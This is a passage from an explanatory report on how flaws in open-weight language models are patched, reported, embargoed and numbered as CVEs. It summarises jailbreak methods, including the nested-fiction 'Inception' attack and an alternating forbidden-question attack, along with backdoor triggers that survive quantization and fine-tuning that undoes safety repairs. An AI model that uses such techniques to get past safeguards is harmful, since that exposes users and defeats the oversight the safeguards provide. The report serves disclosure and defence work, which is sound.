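| Heavily fine-tuned derivative | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
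| Newly trained model with its two weights in the opposite order | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

For the newly trained model, the extra 0.4 lands on the medical weight. The model still answers the dangerous request and becomes warier of harmless medical questions. Real models can have this problem on a huge scale, because two training runs may arrange equivalent parts differently. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a way to line them up. It finds a rearrangement π that matches one model's parts to the other's, applies it to the difference τ, and adds the result to the new model's weights θ, scaled by a factor α:

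patched weights = θ + α π(τ)

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested plain addition on real models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, subtracted the original weights, and added the difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, this produces exactly the same model as adding Meta's update to the Turkish derivative:

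Llama 3.1 + (Turkish Llama 3.0 − Llama 3.0) = Turkish Llama 3.0 + (Llama 3.1 − Llama 3.0)

The Turkish derivative took on a developer's update without any retraining and scored 43.2% on a knowledge test in Turkish both before and after, while the standard Llama 3.1 scored only 27.7%. A Malagasy derivative improved from 30.8% to 32.3%, and a Sinhala one from 29.0% to 32.3%. The standard Llama 3.1 already scored 33.0% in Sinhala, so users of the Sinhala derivative could have done at least as well by switching to it.

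The same researchers found that addition can fail when the tuned snapshot comes from much earlier in training. They took snapshots of the open model OLMo 2 at five points in its training and fine-tuned each on mathematics. Updating a maths-tuned snapshot from the middle of the last training stage to the end of that stage raised its score on school problems from 75.7% to 77.1%. Updating a much earlier snapshot to the same end point cut its score from 45.1% to 19.6%, also far below the 65.5% that the final model scored without maths tuning.

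Repeating the maths training on the failed combination brought it up to 78.6%. The maker of a derivative can therefore recover when plain addition fails, provided they kept the training data. Someone who downloaded the derivative from a stranger usually can't, because they don't have that data.

Lin and colleagues measured only skills, so their results suggest that a derivative can keep what it has learned through an update, but not that a safety correction in the update would take effect. Other researchers have worked on safety corrections directly. *LSSF* (2026) defines a safety vector as the weights of a safe model minus those of an unsafe one. The unsafe model is easy to make, because a small amount of harmful training data is enough to spoil a safe one. *EnchTable* (2025) reports that simply adding the vector to a derivative's weights is unstable and doesn't generalise well, so it adjusts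 the vector's strength to reduce interference with the derivative's own skills. *SafeGene* (2026) similarly recalibrates a reusable adapter for each derivative. A developer can prepare most of such a patch once, but somebody still has to fit it to each derivative and test the result.

### What undoes a repair

Han and Takahashi's tests support Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning about fine-tuning. Six of the seven fine-tuned models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct resisted harmful requests less well than it did, scoring 1 to 14 points lower. A developer's repair would weaken in the same way if integrators fine-tuned the corrected model, so it makes sense to apply a safety patch after fine-tuning.

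*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares how well two kinds of repair hold up. The researchers made models stop giving certain information, either by unlearning it or by training them to refuse or avoid the questions. They then fine-tuned the models on new text with similar sentence structure. The models trained to refuse or avoid the questions recovered almost all the information within a few steps. The unlearned models were also vulnerable, but they recovered less.

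Quantization can also reverse a repair. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, and it proposes a method designed to survive compression. The existing methods probably fail because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so each weight has to be rounded. If the nearest available values are 0.3 and 0.4, a repair that moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34 disappears, because both numbers round to 0.3.

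Compression removes planted flaws less readily than it removes repairs. When Iwahana and colleagues quantized their backdoored Llama to 4 bits, the nonsense-word trigger still worked 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% before. An integrator who downloaded a quantized version of a repaired model could therefore lose the repair, whereas quantizing a backdoored model would leave the backdoor in place. Arif and colleagues avoided the rounding problem in one set of experiments by training their patches on models already in 4-bit form. A developer who repaired the weights themselves would have to test each compressed version separately, including the popular ones that other people make.

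## Who receives a report about an open-weight model

A company that runs a model as a service might notice a jailbreak in its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see one that a researcher finds on her own computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists this loss of visibility among the risks of open release. Before it can start on a repair, the developer depends on people like the researcher to report the flaw, and she has to work out whom to tell.

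### What developers and hosting sites accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports from outsiders. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% took reports without paying, and 8% offered little more than an email address. Among companies whose main product is a model, only 8% had no channel.

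A company can have a reporting channel and still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them. Google refused them, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. Meta excluded AI problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded those it cannot fix directly.

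Companies were far more willing to hear about theft of their models. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, accepted such reports. That category doesn't help someone reporting a flaw in weights the developer has given away. The policies mostly cover services the companies run themselves. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively encourage AI reports, and even those listed AI products and services as in scope much more often than source code or model files.

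*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Meta and Google DeepMind still exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several large developers.

The best evidence on the Chinese developers comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores companies on what they make public. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and *Alibaba Transparency Report* record no bug bounty for the companies' models and no policy on reporting flaws in them. According to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), CRFM's team prepared both reports itself, whereas Meta, Google and OpenAI submitted their own. The team could therefore have missed a channel that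 a company doesn't advertise.

| Developer or host | What outsiders can report |
|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | Security problems, but not jailbreaks |
| Google (Gemma) | Security problems and some attacks on AI systems; for jailbreaks, the feedback buttons in Google's products |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Security problems; jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from people it has accepted into a confidential programme |
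| DeepSeek | No published bounty or disclosure policy found in December 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No published bounty or disclosure policy found in December 2025 |
| Hugging Face (host) | Security problems, including new kinds of AI threat that its policy does not list |

OpenAI has run its programme for reports of weapons-related vulnerabilities for closed models such as GPT-5.5, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept a report about its open-weight gpt-oss models. It is also unclear what reports Mistral or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, would accept.

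Hugging Face is one of the nine encouraging companies, but it did not train most of the models it hosts and can't retrain them. A report about a model's weights still has to reach someone who can retrain that model.

A derivative adds another possible recipient. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that guidance on receiving reports now has to allow for fine-tuned versions that nobody controls. If the researcher found her jailbreak in a medical version of Llama, she would need to try it on the original. If it works there, Meta and the makers of every other Llama derivative have reason to know. If it doesn't, the fine-tuning probably caused the problem, and she should tell whoever uploaded the medical version, who may have left no contact details.

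Reports are most valuable before release, when the developer can still change every copy. In August 2026, Z.AI tried to get early reports on its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### One report to seven companies

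A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a coordinator can notify all of those companies. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) publicly documents one such case.

David Kuzsmar reported a jailbreak he called Inception, in which the attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scene, and then a second scene inside it where the model has no safeguards. Jacob Liddle reported another, in which the attacker asks the model how it should not answer a request, then switches back and forth between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. Inception affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and Liddle's jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak worked with almost exactly the same wording on every service it affected.

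The coordinator notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X 17. The published vendor list does not include Microsoft, although Copilot is among the affected services.

Only DeepSeek supplied a statement for publication, dated 27 March. The example it had received apparently showed the model revealing its system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protections. The coordinator recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception in the same note that names it among the affected services, which is consistent only if a jailbreak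 does not count as a vulnerability.

In the note's one sentence on the remedy, the coordinator wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The note doesn't describe any of these changes.

DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral also publish weights, and changing their services does not fix downloaded copies. The note lists services rather than model versions, so an integrator running its own copy of Llama could not tell from it whether that copy was vulnerable. The note also does not point to a corrected file. The vendor list includes only companies that develop models, with no hosting sites, independent serving companies or integrators.

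The case still shows that a coordinator can get an answer from a developer with no published policy. DeepSeek replied within three weeks, which is more than the public record shows for the other six.

### When a mistake becomes a flaw

DeepSeek's reply depended on what counts as a vulnerability. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had proposed avoiding that argument by having developers accept reports of any flaw. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which would include a biased answer.

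They argue that the usual disclosure process suits models badly because everybody expects models to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one spam message in an inbox, but a simple recipe for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. A claim that a model is biased is harder to judge because the person making it may have picked unrepresentative examples. A company can also dismiss a sound report by saying that the errors fall within the model's normal rate, which outsiders usually can't check.

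Their proposal has four parts:

- The developer expands the model card, the document published with a model, to state what the model is for and what it is not for.
- The scope grows to include common uses that the developer did not foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes between the developer and the finder.
- Software automatically checks whether a reported problem can be reproduced.

Open weights make it easier for a panel to check a report. Anyone can run the same file with the same settings, so the panel doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. With a closed service, the company may change the model before anyone else has checked the report.

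### The OLMo trial

Cattell and Ghosh helped test the proposal at DEF CON in August 2024 on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit that also publishes the model's training data and code. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had for rewards.

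The organisers had written a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Participants had to show that it fell short. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, sat in a corner of the room and judged each report on three questions:

1. Significance: is the problem important?
2. Evidence: does the data support the claim?
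3. Consistency: does the behaviour contradict the documentation?

The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that had failed.

Most reports failed at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had found one example of a kind of failure that the developer already knew about. Many security researchers found this strange, because in ordinary software one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists.

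A little arithmetic shows why the judges wanted more. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests, and its documentation says so. The chance that a person who tries 200 such requests will get at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

People should expect an occasional harmful answer from a model that works as described. But if a particular way of phrasing requests produces harmful answers 30 times in 100, the documentation is wrong.

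The judges changed the rules during the first day because participants were getting discouraged. They offered $50 for an interesting single example and kept the $500 reward for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying for single examples at the end of that day.

One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. He then earned some $50 rewards, and was annoyed again when those ended. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic evidence. He won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, for a total of $2,350 including the earlier rewards. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments. They recommend that developers reward single examples, but with limits.

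Many reports involved more than OLMo's weights, because the organisers had paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful requests and answers. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than returning a refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. While reading reports, the judges discovered that this setting, which participants could not see, was more permissive than they had expected and made jailbreaks easier.

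At DEF CON, the same panel could deal with both the model and the faulty setting. In an ordinary product, the Allen Institute would be responsible for OLMo, and an integrator would be responsible for how it connected WildGuard. A finder who sees only the finished product can't tell which one to contact. If the finder reports the problem to the model's developer, the developer might reply, correctly but unhelpfully, that the weights are behaving normally.

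The trial's immediate result was better documentation. After a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, the judges changed the model card to rule out that use, but the weights stayed the same. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

A changed model card helps an integrator much less than a patch. A company that had already built a legal assistant on OLMo would have to reread the card to learn that the developer no longer supported its product. The company would then know to stop using OLMo for that purpose, but it would have no fix.

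The trial also showed that judging reports takes a lot of work. The panel needed specialists in law and other fields, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. They suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a certain use should consider prohibiting that use. Someone who fine-tunes a model as a hobby lacks the expert volunteers and face-to-face contact with participants that the Allen Institute had.

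### One form, many recipients

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the DEF CON trial, wanted to make reporting less work. They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, and only three let the finder stay anonymous. The number of questions ranged from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which collects information about attacks on AI. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the finder had accessed the model, although developers said they needed both.

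Developers ran four of the 12 forms, two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. Each covered only that company's own systems, so someone who found a flaw in Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek would have had to use one of the other eight, which were run by coordinators, government agencies and incident databases.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, replaces the separate forms with one. It works as follows:

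1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI does not take the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
3. Otherwise the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory and the longest version has about 30.
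4. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.
5. It uses the name of the affected model to suggest developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the file.
6. The finder chooses among them, or simply downloads the report and sends it herself.

The CERT Coordination Center is one possible recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can pass a report to VINCE, the centre's platform for handling vulnerabilities. Staff then review the report and, if they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also publish a note and assign a CVE identifier. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis there, said that someone who finds a problem in one model isn't looking at whether other vendors and integrators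 share it, so the coordinator would check that.

FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, would suit open-weight models well, but it does not fully work yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026 and describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produces a list of addressees and a file to send them. This may still save a lot of time, since Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that filling in a dozen separate forms could take a day or more.

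Longpre and colleagues also leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model. Most flaws in open-weight models spread in these ways. FLARE-AI can look up who made Llama, but it can't yet trace a flaw from Llama to the derivatives and products built on it. The team consulted 49 experts, mostly from North American and European organisations. The developers represented included Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

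*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report marked "Llama 3.3". A hospital that runs Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same tag. The coordinator would then not need to compile a list of the model's users, because those who wanted reports would sign up themselves. But an attacker could sign up too, unless the coordinator vetted subscribers or sent them only what it was ready to publish.

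### Confidentiality and the case for a clearinghouse

Finders admitted to a bounty programme may lose the right to warn anyone else. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's programme need consent to disclose jailbreaks outside it, even after Anthropic has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company's terms clearly allow a participant to tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

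This matters for open-weight models even though the programmes cover closed ones. Suppose someone reports a ChatGPT jailbreak under the agreement, then discovers that it also works on Qwen. They may risk a breach of contract if they tell Alibaba or a company that has built a product on Qwen.

Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports without requiring a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic opened the unpaid programme after the US government intervened over the model. The programme covers only Fable 5 jailbreaks that produce help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

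Finders outside these programmes may get no response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the address the company gives for reporting problems with its models and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, since a record that a company knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains this case.

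They propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would do four things:

- It would accept reports all year round, after checking who the finders are.
- It would grade every report against the same published standard, instead of leaving each developer to grade attacks on its own product.
- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough for a fix.
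- It would then help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

Google disagrees and has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain how they had obtained it. Google neither acknowledged the complaint nor offered a way to follow its progress.

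For closed models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the stronger argument. Anthropic built a filter against the reported Fable 5 jailbreak within weeks, which it could hardly have done without knowing the method. Google is right that a fix for downloaded weights is slow, but that is a reason to start sooner. Google's alternative is useless for these weights, because someone running Gemma through llama.cpp has no Google button to press.

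The clearinghouse would need changes to serve open-weight models. Its proposed recipients are developers and governments, which is enough when the developer runs the only copy but leaves out integrators and serving companies. The time-to-fix figures would also need a new definition, because a developer may publish corrected weights long before most products use them.

In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* set out more cautious advice from the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Professional Security reports that the advice draws partly on the institute's experience of helping to run and judge a public contest in attacking AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies welcome programmes that invite the public to find ways round safeguards, provided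 the developer clearly defines what counts as success, looks for weaknesses itself and deals with them before inviting outsiders, and makes reports easy to track and reproduce.

They also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, as the OLMo judges found, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, and how developers should cooperate on an attack that works on several models. Both questions are harder for open-weight models. The same jailbreak might be trivial in a program that writes birthday poems and serious in one that can send a company's emails, and the developer doesn't know which of these programs exist.

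### What an embargo can achieve

The React embargo involved a manageable number of hosting providers and software projects, and the CERT Coordination Center had to notify seven companies about the two jailbreaks. There are far more users to warn about a vulnerability in a popular open-weight model. By December 2025, Stanford CRFM had recorded Alibaba's claims that its Qwen models had more than 300 million downloads, over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and over 90,000 business deployments through Alibaba's cloud service.

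In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports to data providers, model hosts, app developers and others before telling the public. They acknowledge that companies often build models into products without announcing it, so it would be difficult for the center to identify everyone who should know.

Sending the report to everyone on a complete list would make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the secret, the chance that all n recipients keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a p of one in a thousand is probably optimistic.

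| Number of recipients | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

An embargo can therefore keep a flaw secret among dozens of organisations, but not among all the integrators of a popular model. Most integrators will learn about the flaw at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. A description of a jailbreak may be enough to carry it out, so integrators may have even less time to respond than React's users had.

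A short embargo could still be worthwhile if the coordinator chose the recipients well. The original developer needs time to prepare and test corrected weights. A few large serving companies could install them or add filters before publication, protecting many users the coordinator could never contact. Alibaba could do this for the businesses that use Qwen through its cloud. Hosting sites could prepare a warning for the model's page and for the pages of derivatives whose uploaders have named the parent model.

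How much needs to stay secret also depends on the flaw. An embargo on a jailbreak mainly protects integrators with publicly accessible products, since people who hold the weights don't need the jailbreak. With a backdoor, the coordinator could tell everyone which file is affected but keep the trigger private. Integrators could then replace the file immediately, if a clean version existed, and new attackers wouldn't learn how to exploit the old one.

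## Identifiers and databases for AI vulnerabilities

When an embargo ends, each integrator has to find out whether the flaw affects anything it runs. For ordinary software, scanners do much of this checking by comparing the programs on an organisation's machines with a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, each with a CVE identifier. Security specialists disagree about whether flaws in model weights belong in that catalogue.

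### How a vulnerability gets its number

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, runs the CVE Program, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, pays for it. More than 530 numbering authorities assign CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are companies that number vulnerabilities in their own products. Others are open-source projects, researchers, coordinators or national response teams.

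The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, set out the procedure:

1. The finder asks the authority with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the product's supplier.
2. The authority decides whether there is a vulnerability. The definition covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.
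3. If the problem is already public and the authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides instead. It can tell another authority to assign the identifier.
4. The authority publishes a record within 72 hours of making the identifier public.

A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in English and include a public reference. It should list the versions that contain a fix, although authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. The CVE Program recommends taking the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of general kinds of mistake. For example, "buffer overflow" is a CWE category, while a CVE record describes a specific buffer overflow in one product.

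Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* how a vulnerability record reaches the people who need it. If a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a machine, the organisation can look up that version, see that it has CVE-2017-9788, and know to update. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) accepts only vulnerabilities that have a CVE identifier. US regulations require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". As a result, a serious flaw that is public but has no identifier can be missing from everyone's list of things to fix.

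The lookup needs a reliable name and version, which even software can lack. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told a forum in July 2026 that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a faulty component with the products that contain it. Models are even harder to identify. Spring and colleagues observed that organisations often don't list models among their assets, and the uploader of a derivative model can call it anything.

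### NVIDIA's two tests

NVIDIA accepts that some AI problems deserve a CVE identifier, but thinks it should almost always go to the framework that loads the model or the application that uses it. It proposes two tests for giving one to a model:

1. Has the model failed at its intended task of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

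NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in nearly every case. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to extract its training data or trick it into giving a wrong answer. Recording this again for each new model would give users of the records nothing to act on.

The exception is a backdoor that someone plants by poisoning the training data. The poisoned weights are a distinct file that users can look for, and the bad behaviour is reproducible. Even here, NVIDIA thinks checking where files and data came from is often better.

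The second test is sensible, but more flaws pass it than NVIDIA acknowledges. For example, Chen and colleagues' retraining made a Qwen model much harder to hijack with injected instructions. If Alibaba published a version like that, a record could include instructions for integrators to replace the old file, just as the Apache record includes instructions to update. A record about one attack on one model with a corrected file would be useful, unlike a record about jailbreaks in general.

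The first test depends on the model's intended task. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is applying its weights as trained. But the CVE definition includes violations of an implicit security policy, and a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for malware has a fairly clear policy.

CVE-2019-8760, which Spring and colleagues cite, is a partial precedent. It identifies a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. Apple fixed the vulnerability by improving the machine-learning models. However, the identifier belongs to an Apple product rather than a weight file, so NVIDIA could reasonably count it as an application flaw.

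Other companies are keener to use the existing system. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards to become part of established frameworks such as the CVE Program.

### A note about an entire training method

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried publishing a vulnerability note about gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which most neural networks learn. The note, VU#425163, concerns networks that sort inputs into categories. An attacker can change an input by less than some small amount and make the network give it a label of the attacker's choice. In one demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes.

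The CERT/CC note gives readers little to act on. It lists no vendors, because it describes a general problem and companies tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, so it recommended adversarial training and ordinary layers of protection around the model. The note's severity score is 0, but every field used to calculate it is blank, so presumably nobody scored the problem.

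Three of the note's four authors then worked with April Galyardt on the paper by Spring and colleagues, a thought experiment about what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. They gave VU#425163 the maximum severity score, 10.0, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is based on the reasonable worst case. In that case, an attacker might reach the model over a network without logging in or needing help from a user, and the fooled model might be driving a car.

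Spring and colleagues suspected the scoring system was at fault. An algorithm has so many uses that nobody can say what its reasonable worst case is. They expected the same problem with trained models, most of which would score above 9. An open-weight model that summarises meeting notes in one company and runs commands in another would get a single score, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

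The paper also concludes that the note qualified for a CVE identifier under the numbering rules of the time. Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed and preferred a CWE category. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor was responsible for fixing the flaw. Many organisations also have to fix anything with a CVE identifier by a deadline, which they could not do here. The paper does not recommend either option.

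A CWE category suits a weakness that nearly all models share, such as poor handling of manipulated inputs. CWE-1039 already covered this weakness in automated recognition systems in 2020. Cisco notes that a CWE working group now reviews proposals for further AI categories. But an integrator can't tell from a category whether a particular model file is affected.

### Numbering a trained model

In their second thought experiment, Spring and colleagues gave identifiers to trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern kept two published object detectors from detecting its wearer. They called the imaginary record CVE-tee.

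A trained model fits the CVE system much better than an algorithm does, because it has a defined version and may stay in use for years. Advice about a vulnerability in a model can also be more specific. For example, if a T-shirt's printed pattern can fool the model that detects people on a building's cameras, the building's guards could switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one.

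They saw several drawbacks:

- All trained models at the time were vulnerable to an attacker who knew how the developer had defended them, so every new model would start life with an open record.
- Researchers might stop sharing models if they saw an identifier as a mark against their work.
- Other people had made many versions of the two detectors, and keeping track of them all would take a lot of effort.

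The first drawback is weaker if records cover specific attacks with measured results, because being "vulnerable to something" would not be enough for an entry. The third drawback has become much worse, because Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred model records a year and Hugging Face now hosts millions of public model repositories.

The number of records would depend heavily on how authorities treated derivatives. Under the current rules, products that share vulnerable code must share one identifier. If shared weights count as shared code, a single identifier could cover a flaw in Qwen and every derivative that inherits it. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and an authority that is unsure whether products share vulnerable code should give them separate identifiers. Because Qwen has so many derivatives, a literal reading of the rules could produce an enormous number of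 records for one inherited flaw. One shared identifier, with the status of each derivative listed under it, would be far easier to use.

### The CVE Program's current position

The CVE Program does not exclude models. Its rules forbid authorities from assigning or refusing an identifier solely because a product uses AI. There is no separate guidance on weights, so authorities have to apply the program's general software rules.

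| Situation | Relevant rule | Probable result for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has put a backdoor in a published model | Authorities *may* treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability | An identifier is possible but not guaranteed |
| A researcher plants a backdoor for a study | Authorities *must not* number flaws made deliberately for research or teaching | No identifier |
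| A jailbreak defeats the model's refusals | Getting past "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation *should not* count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective | Probably no identifier, but open to dispute |
| The developer says its model has a vulnerability | Other authorities *should* agree | An identifier is likely |
| Nobody has repaired the flaw | Authorities *should* assign an identifier anyway | The missing patch is no obstacle |

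The jailbreak rule fits an external filter better than it fits the model's own training, because a filter is a detection technique that everyone expects to miss some things. Whether refusals learned in training also count as a mitigation technique is a matter of judgement. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign the identifier, which would favour the finder.

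The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance since at least the start of January 2025, when its AI working group was drafting a position on AI-related vulnerabilities, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Two weeks later the group told the Board that a survey of its members on when to assign identifiers had produced "surprisingly mixed results". In October it showed the Board a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI, which covered problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view but allows for exceptions.

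In a separate 2026 initiative, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in software. It does not create identifiers for flaws in the models themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as numbering authorities. The pilot lasts six months before a formal review.

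The companies must have people validate each finding, and must notify the software's maintainers before publishing. They also have to identify the product by its repository or a download. This would suit open-weight models well, because most have a repository on a hosting site.

The pilot responds to a large volume of reports about software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVE records for 2025 and quotes a forecast of 70,135 for 2026. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had attributed 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, which implies that the total had already passed the forecast. Katie Noble, a CVE Program board member, said in August that she did not think the programme could keep up.

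This strain strengthens NVIDIA's argument against records that users can't act on. It is a weaker argument against assigning an identifier to a model flaw that has a corrected file, because that record would save many integrators from investigating the same problem separately.

### AI in the existing records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, searched about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 for AI-related vulnerabilities. He built a system of several AI agents that sorted each record into one of three groups, with one agent proposing an answer and another criticising it.

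| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |

The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards agency. Some types hardly appeared. Adversarial records started to become more common in 2024.

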